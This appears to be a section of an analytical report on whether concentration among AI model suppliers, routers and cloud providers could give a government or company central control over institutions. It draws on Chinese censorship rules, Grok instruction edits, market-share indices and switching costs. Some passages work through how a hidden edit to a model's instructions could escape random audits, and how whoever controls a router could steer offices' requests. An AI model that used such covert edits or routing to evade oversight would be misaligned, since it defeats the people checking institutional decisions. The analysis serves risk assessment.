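Hegseth's January 2026 order applied to every company that sells AI services to his department, so the number of suppliers did not affect the terms. A government can also impose conditions on models it doesn't buy. After Grok produced insults about President Erdogan in July 2025, a Turkish court ordered restrictions on access to the chatbot's content in Turkey, eWeek reports.

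China regulates what AI models may output, and companies must comply before they offer a model to the public. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert the state. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms.

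Official technical guidance from 2024 sets test scores for these duties. A company should keep a list of at least 500 questions that its model ought to refuse, and the model should refuse at least 95 per cent of them. The company should also keep a list of at least 500 questions that the model ought to answer, and the model should refuse no more than 5 per cent of those. A model that avoided politics altogether would fail the second test, so a developer has to train its model, or filter the answers, to refuse roughly what the state wants refused.

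The political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu compared Chinese and foreign models in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), using 145 questions about Chinese politics. The models from DeepSeek and Baidu refused roughly a third of the questions, while those from OpenAI and Meta refused fewer than 3 per cent. The Chinese models' answers also tended to be shorter and less accurate. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the 2023 rules, because Chinese models also learn from text that censors have filtered, and a cautious company may make its model refuse more than the rules require.

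Still, having many suppliers wouldn't help a Chinese citizen much. Suppose she puts a forbidden question to three models. If each company chose its own policy and each model had an independent one-in-three chance of refusing, all three would refuse about 4 per cent of the time. If all three instead follow the same official policy and meet its target for that question, each refuses at least 95 per cent of the time, and all three refuse at least about 86 per cent of the time, even if their lapses are independent.

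The companies can be real competitors and still offer no independent judgment on these questions, like the companies that sold facial recognition to Chinese police. Central control in this case works through the developers, who have to do the training themselves to stay in business. It doesn't depend on a shared model or on any official having access to a running copy.

The state has strong control over the services that most people use, but there are gaps. The Measures cover services for the public in mainland China, so they don't apply to a model that a company or university uses only internally. Several Chinese developers also publish their weights, and anyone abroad with enough skill and computing power can retrain those models to answer questions they were trained to refuse.

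### Reach and detection

Neither xAI nor OpenAI published a count of the people affected, so the reach of most of these changes is known only by product.

| Case | Means | Who decided | Reach | When outsiders knew | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, May 2025 | Instructions | An employee, according to xAI | Grok's replies on X | Within hours | xAI reversed the edit |
| Grok, July 2025 | Instructions, through a code update | xAI, by accident on its own account | Grok's replies on X | Within 16 hours | xAI paused replies and removed the code |
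| Fable 5, June 2026 | Withdrawal | US government; Anthropic extended it to everyone | All customers worldwide | The same day | The government lifted its order |
| Cursor, August 2026 | Threat of withdrawal | OpenAI | One product's users | 76 days ahead | A new contract |
| Gemini, December 2026 | Replacement with newer models | Google | All requests for two older models | Weeks ahead, if they read the notice | Nothing; it is permanent |
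| China, since 2023 | Training and filters | Chinese government | Public services in mainland China | Rules are public; effects need testing | Still in force |

People noticed the Grok changes quickly because the results were absurd and public. Someone competent trying to seize power would avoid both. Suppose an edit to a tax office's instructions alters 50 of its 100,000 decisions in a year, and officials check a random 1 per cent of decisions. They would have about a 40 per cent chance of checking at least one altered decision, and they would still have to recognise it as wrong. It would help if an independent body could read the instructions, which are easier to check than the decisions, but it would need to see what the copies actually load. xAI was already publishing Grok's instructions before July 2025, and it said the trouble came from old text that a different piece of code had added.

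Nobody in these cases used copies of a model to override a court, a legislature or an army. Grok's changed replies embarrassed xAI and gave it no power over anyone. The people who lost access to Fable 5 when it was suspended had other tools, and SpaceX could have sold its programming tool without OpenAI's models. In the dispute with the department, soldiers and officials still did the work, and judges ruled against the government. China comes closest to concentrated control, but the Communist Party held power long before language models existed, and its rules for AI extend a censorship system it had already built with human staff.

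The table also can only include cases that came to light. A change that stayed hidden would be missing, so the short detection times can't show how often outsiders would catch a hidden change.

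## How many suppliers institutions depend on

The suspension of Fable 5 did limited harm because customers could turn to other models. If one model did most of a state's work, withdrawing it would do far more harm, so it matters how close institutions are to relying on a single supplier. Market researchers have measured this reliance among businesses, mostly American ones, but much less is public about what governments buy and use.

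### Where the market shares come from

By one widely repeated estimate, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have 88 per cent of the business market for language models used through programming interfaces, which let a customer's own software send requests to a model. *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), a report by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, gives Anthropic 40 per cent, OpenAI 27 and Google 21. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026), a paper on companies that use several suppliers, repeats these figures.

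In November 2025 the researchers surveyed 495 people who make decisions about AI at American companies already using it. Respondents reported how much of their AI work went to each model. The researchers weighted the answers by the size of each company's operations and compared the results with published accounts where these existed. They describe the 88 per cent as a share of usage, but their method estimates spending. The two can differ a lot, because customers spend more on an expensive model for the same amount of work.

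Menlo Ventures discloses in its report that it has invested in Anthropic, the company its estimate puts first. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, by a16z, another venture capital firm, puts OpenAI first, with about 56 per cent of spending. The two firms surveyed different companies and may have counted different products, so their disagreement doesn't show which estimate is wrong, and it remains uncertain which supplier is the largest.

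*The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) gives Anthropic 32 per cent, OpenAI 25 and Google 20, the same figures Menlo Ventures (2025) published in mid-2025, when it measured use instead of spending. All these documents put Anthropic first, but their figures match one investor's surveys, so they don't independently confirm the ranking.

### A concentration index

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the suppliers' market shares:

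$$H=\sum_i s_i^2$$

If the shares *s* are in per cent, a monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal suppliers score 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal suppliers that would produce the same score. In late 2025, the three largest suppliers contributed 40² + 27² + 21² = 2,770. The remaining 12 per cent adds almost nothing if many tiny companies share it, and 144 if one company holds it all.

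| Estimate | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Others | Index | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, spending (Tully and colleagues) | 12% | 50% | 7% | 31% | 2,693 to 3,654 | 2.7 to 3.7 |
| Mid-2025, use (Menlo Ventures) | 32% | 25% | 20% | Llama 9%, DeepSeek 1%, rest 13% | 2,131 to 2,300 | 4.3 to 4.7 |
| Late 2025, spending (Tully and colleagues) | 40% | 27% | 21% | 12% | 2,770 to 2,914 | 3.4 to 3.6 |

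Under the 2023 American merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800, and this one is above that on every estimate. On a16z's figures, OpenAI's share alone would put the index at 3,136 or more. All of these numbers are still far below the index for a monopoly. Between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI's share of spending fell by almost half, but its rivals gained most of what it lost, and the index for spending changed little, if it rose at all.

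The index divided by 10,000 is the chance that two randomly chosen dollars go to the same supplier. Suppose a ministry, a police force and a tax office each picked a supplier at random, with probabilities equal to the shares from late 2025. Any given two would pick the same one about 28 per cent of the time, and all three would do so about 9 per cent of the time (0.4³ + 0.27³ + 0.21³ ≈ 0.09).

Offices of the same government may end up with the same supplier because they buy through the same purchasing agency, follow the same security rules and need to exchange files. Suppose three equally large countries each use a different supplier for everything. The international market would score 3,333 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, but each state would score 10,000, and each supplier could reach every office in one country. The international score can therefore understate how much a particular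 state depends on one supplier. For political control, the most important measure is the index for one country's army, police, courts and tax office, weighted by how much of their work each model does.

### Who paid whom in October 2026

The newest figures come from Ramp, an American company that handles other businesses' card payments and invoices. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that in October 2026, 44.8 per cent of Ramp's business customers paid Anthropic, 40.6 per cent paid OpenAI and 6.3 per cent paid SpaceXAI, formerly called xAI. A business that pays two suppliers counts towards both, so these percentages are not market shares and can't go into the index.

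Only 56.8 per cent of the businesses paid for any AI, while the shares that paid Anthropic and OpenAI add up to 85.4 per cent. At least 28.6 per cent must therefore have paid both companies, which is half of those that paid for AI. Earlier in the year, *Anthropic's breakout month* (Kharazian, 2026) had put the overlap at 16 per cent, up from 8 per cent a year before. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* also suggests that companies add suppliers without dropping old ones. Only 11 per cent of teams had changed supplier in the past year, while 66 per cent had moved to a newer model from a supplier they already used.

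A contract with a second supplier does not necessarily give an institution a replacement if the first withdraws its model. Kharazian notes that engineers may prefer one company's model and the sales team another's. A government that worked this way would have two suppliers in total but only one in each office. If the police lost their model, they couldn't assume that the tax office's model would do their work until somebody had tried it.

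Ramp's figures have several weaknesses. Its customers are mostly American, and The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* (2026) points out that the figures don't show how much customers spend. They also probably miss much of the use of Google's models. Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?* put Google at only 4.7 per cent in February, but Gemini comes bundled with office software that Google already sells to many businesses. Ramp (2026) also sells a service that moves requests between suppliers' models, so it gains if customers see those models as interchangeable.

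Spending is much more concentrated among customers than among suppliers. Kharazian reports that 1 per cent of the businesses in a sample account for 80 per cent of the sample's spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of these big customers are venture-backed technology and finance companies. The typical one spends about $10,200 per employee per month, compared with $16.32 for the median firm. They have bargaining power that a town council or a small ministry would lack.

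*The Inference Bottleneck* examines when a developer would worsen its service to customers who compete with its own products. About 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses and programming interfaces, so the paper concludes that treating these customers equally is close to the most profitable policy. It treats coding separately, because Anthropic's Claude Code competes with Cursor and other tools built on the same models. The profit motive therefore discourages arbitrary cutoffs, but it protects customers roughly in proportion to what they pay, and it wouldn't restrain an executive who valued power over a state more than revenue.

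### Leads that change hands

A supplier could dominate institutions more easily if no rival could overtake it, but so far a rival usually has. Menlo estimated that OpenAI had half the market in 2023. In April 2026 Anthropic passed OpenAI among Ramp's customers, by 34.4 per cent to 32.3, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). Noahpinion described a business dominated by two giants, with Meta and xAI apparently unable to keep up. But SpaceXAI's share of Ramp's customers then rose from 4.1 to 6.3 per cent in October alone.

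The lead in capability has changed even more often than the lead in sales. Epoch AI counts 17 changes between February 2024 and June 2026, or about one every seven weeks. This is strong evidence against a lasting lead during that period, but weaker evidence of wide competition, because two companies that kept overtaking each other would produce the same count as ten. It also doesn't rule out the sudden acceleration that Cotra fears, which would follow a long period of close competition.

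Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months in 2026. If every closed supplier cut off a tax office, the office could switch to an open model roughly four months behind, provided it had the computers and staff to run one. That model could still handle most of the office's work. It might not be good enough for an intelligence agency facing a rival with the newest hacking model.

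It is harder to judge how many institutions are ready to make this move. Vercel runs a gateway that passes software developers' requests to different models. TechRadar's *AI models are becoming outdated at record speed* (2026) reports that open-weight models handled 56 per cent of the gateway's tokens in September, up from 13 per cent in April. Open-weight models accounted for 14 per cent of spending, which implies that a token from a closed model cost about eight times as much on average.

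Ordinary businesses use open models far less. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) found that 6.4 per cent of the businesses that paid for AI in August used them. Ramp thinks this figure is too high, because it includes customers of services that also offer closed models. On OpenRouter, another gateway, open models sometimes handled over 30 per cent of tokens, but *State of AI* (2026) found that more than half of their use was for role play and storytelling. Software developers have clearly learned to use open models as substitutes, but a typical office would probably still have to learn how.

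### How long a switch takes

Vercel's customers seem to change models with little trouble. TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models* (2026) reports that a model's use on Vercel's gateway peaks within four weeks of its launch and has a half-life of about six weeks. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports much more difficulty in a VentureBeat survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. In October, 47 per cent said their company had replaced the model in a working system in the past year and kept the rest of the system. Of these, 70 per cent said the change took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, 36 per cent said it took more than a month, and only 13 per cent found it almost effortless.

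The new model did at least as well as the old one for 55 per cent of the companies that switched. For the others, performance dropped, and they either reworked the surrounding software or went back to the old model.

These findings are compatible, because the difficulty of switching models depends on the use. A programmer can point a coding tool at a new model in minutes and check the result by eye. A system that scores tax returns has instructions, tests and connections that engineers designed around one model, and a new model may respond to all of them differently. Fine-tuning adds to the work. PayPal's head of AI products told VentureBeat that the company now does less fine-tuning, partly because it has to start again with each new model. Most important government uses would resemble the tax system more than the coding tool. The survey may understate the difficulty of leaving a supplier,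 since it didn't separate changes of supplier from upgrades to the same supplier's next model.

Suppose a ministry has 40 systems built on one model. Each takes three weeks to move to another model, and the ministry's engineers can work on four at a time. Moving them all would take 30 weeks, or about seven months.

Contracts seem to be a smaller obstacle than engineering. According to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*, businesses that have signed or seen OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts told the company's economist that the terms aren't particularly restrictive. This evidence is second-hand and comes from private buyers in a period of falling prices. A supplier with no close rival could ask for stricter terms.

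### What rival models share

Companies increasingly use routers, programs that send each request to a suitable model. Ramp's router offers models from OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI as well as several open ones, and moves requests to another provider if one fails. This is a sensible defence against a supplier withdrawing its service, but an office that uses a router may stop paying attention to which model it gets. The co-founder of Tetrate, which sells a similar product, told VentureBeat that some of his customers no longer care which model they get.

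Whoever controls the router can switch every office to a different model at once, without the consent of anyone lower down. If a government ran one router for all its departments, having competing suppliers would protect it from any single supplier, but the official in charge of the router would hold central control. That official could send requests about tax to a cautious model and requests about journalists to a compliant one. The router could also add instructions to every request before it reached a model.

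Suppliers can also share a cloud company. Suppose the three largest all rented their computers from the same one. Customers would still see three competitors, and the index for training and updates would still be about 2,800. For withdrawal, the three would count as one supplier with 88 per cent of the market, and the index would be at least 7,744. In reality the suppliers use several clouds, and some own data centres, so the true figure is somewhere in between. The number of suppliers a state has can therefore differ from one means of central control to another.

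Nvidia designs most of the specialised chips that run AI models, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones. A chip maker has much less control than a cloud company over copies that are already running, because it can't ordinarily rewrite their instructions or stop them. But chip makers and governments that restrict chip exports can decide who gets new chips, and over several years that could determine which suppliers survive.

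Institutions sometimes don't know which AI models they depend on. Tully and colleagues report that Cursor had used Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, as the base for its own internal model. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses companies' announcements to trace similar links, including Adobe's use of Google's cloud to run AI models. A police force might buy software from three firms that had all built on the same model. If its contracts didn't require the firms to disclose this, it might not find out until all three products failed together.

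### The models that most customers can't use

Market shares also leave out models that developers don't sell freely. Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos through Project Glasswing. *The Inference Bottleneck* notes that these partners included Google and Microsoft, which develop competing models, and that Anthropic had promised a path to broader release once safeguards were ready. OpenAI has said that it limits GPT-6 Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. The version on general sale refuses advanced hacking requests.

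These limits help to keep hacking tools from criminals, and giving direct rivals access means that Anthropic is not the only company that can use the model, which reduces the danger of exclusive access. But the developer chooses who gets access, and is unlikely to choose an opposition party, a newspaper or the courts of a small country. These bodies would need to detect a plot by someone who had such a model, yet they may have no supplier of the most capable hacking models.

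Early access can also be purely commercial. According to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Google lets partners including Accenture, Deloitte and McKinsey build with unreleased versions of its models. Firms like these also advise governments. A few months' head start for consultants is a much smaller concern than restricted hacking tools, but counts of paying customers don't measure this advantage either.

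### Public bodies

Governments are still a small market for specialised AI products. Tully and colleagues estimate that such products for government earned $350 million in 2025, about 1 per cent of the $37 billion that companies spent on generative AI. The estimate understates government use because it would exclude a ministry's ordinary ChatGPT or Claude subscription.

In the United States, the Department of War has used Claude for intelligence analysis and operational planning. These uses mostly produce advice, though advice on what to attack can matter a great deal. In Britain, the uses Dunn's sources described were drafting and summarising. There is no record in either country of a model having the final say over an arrest, a prosecution or a tax penalty.

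The clearest American plan to go further concerned regulations. Schneier and Sanders (2025) write that the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting office that Elon Musk unofficially led, intended to use an "AI Deregulation Decision Tool" to eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules. Their essay is openly critical of the office and describes only what the office planned to do.

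Even so, the plan illustrates how AI could reduce the number of people a government needs without removing the need for people entirely. If officials spent ten minutes approving each of 100,000 proposed repeals, the work would take nearly 17,000 hours, or about a year for nine people. The administration would need only about nine people willing to approve the repeals, whereas officials in many agencies would once have had to analyse the rules and could have objected. Courts could still block the repeals, so the main loss would be of checks within the executive branch.

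Schneier and Sanders want agencies to publish how each use of AI follows a common set of principles, and cite Canada as an example. This would help outsiders notice when many offices rely on one model. It would help more if agencies also had to disclose which model each product uses, who can change the model's instructions, and how long replacing it would take.

### How far AI is from running institutions

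Stevens (2026) concludes in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours. Agents doing much of the work on their own would presumably keep going at weekends, and an even spread across the week would put 14.3 per cent of token use on Sundays. In Ramp's records of businesses' token use, the Sunday share was 9.8 per cent in the last quarter of 2025 and 6.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as for card payments.

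The conclusion is reasonable, but the test could miss some autonomous work. An agent that answers customers' complaints, for example, will be busiest when customers complain, even if no employee is watching it. Also, although Sunday's share of use fell, the amount of Sunday use rose if total use grew by more than about 56 per cent over the period, which is likely given how fast the market expanded. The figures show that supervised work was growing faster than the work that ran through the weekend.

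Other evidence also suggests that most AI works within limits set by people. In late 2025, Tully and colleagues classed only 16 per cent of large companies' deployments as true agents, meaning systems that plan, act and adjust to the results. The rest mostly followed fixed steps. In October 2026, engineering teams still accounted for 72 per cent of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Their work is important, but a state doesn't depend on their consent the way it depends on soldiers'.

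Institutions therefore seem far from meeting the argument's first premise, that copies have replaced so many people that those who remain can't stop a ruler by refusing to cooperate. They are closer to the second and third, because a few developers already supply most of the models and a government can impose the same terms on all of them. This order may matter because a country could settle on its suppliers, routers and central contracts while AI is only drafting memos, and still have them when AI begins to make decisions.

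That change could come quickly once it starts. Customer support rose from 0.8 per cent of Ramp's classified spending in June 2026 to 13.3 per cent in October. The dataset is new and the sum is still modest, but much of a benefits office's work is similar to answering complaints from the public. The danger would grow most if police forces and armies let models act without approval and one office hosted and instructed those models for all of them. It would also grow if a supplier's lead lasted longer than the months a ministry needs to switch.
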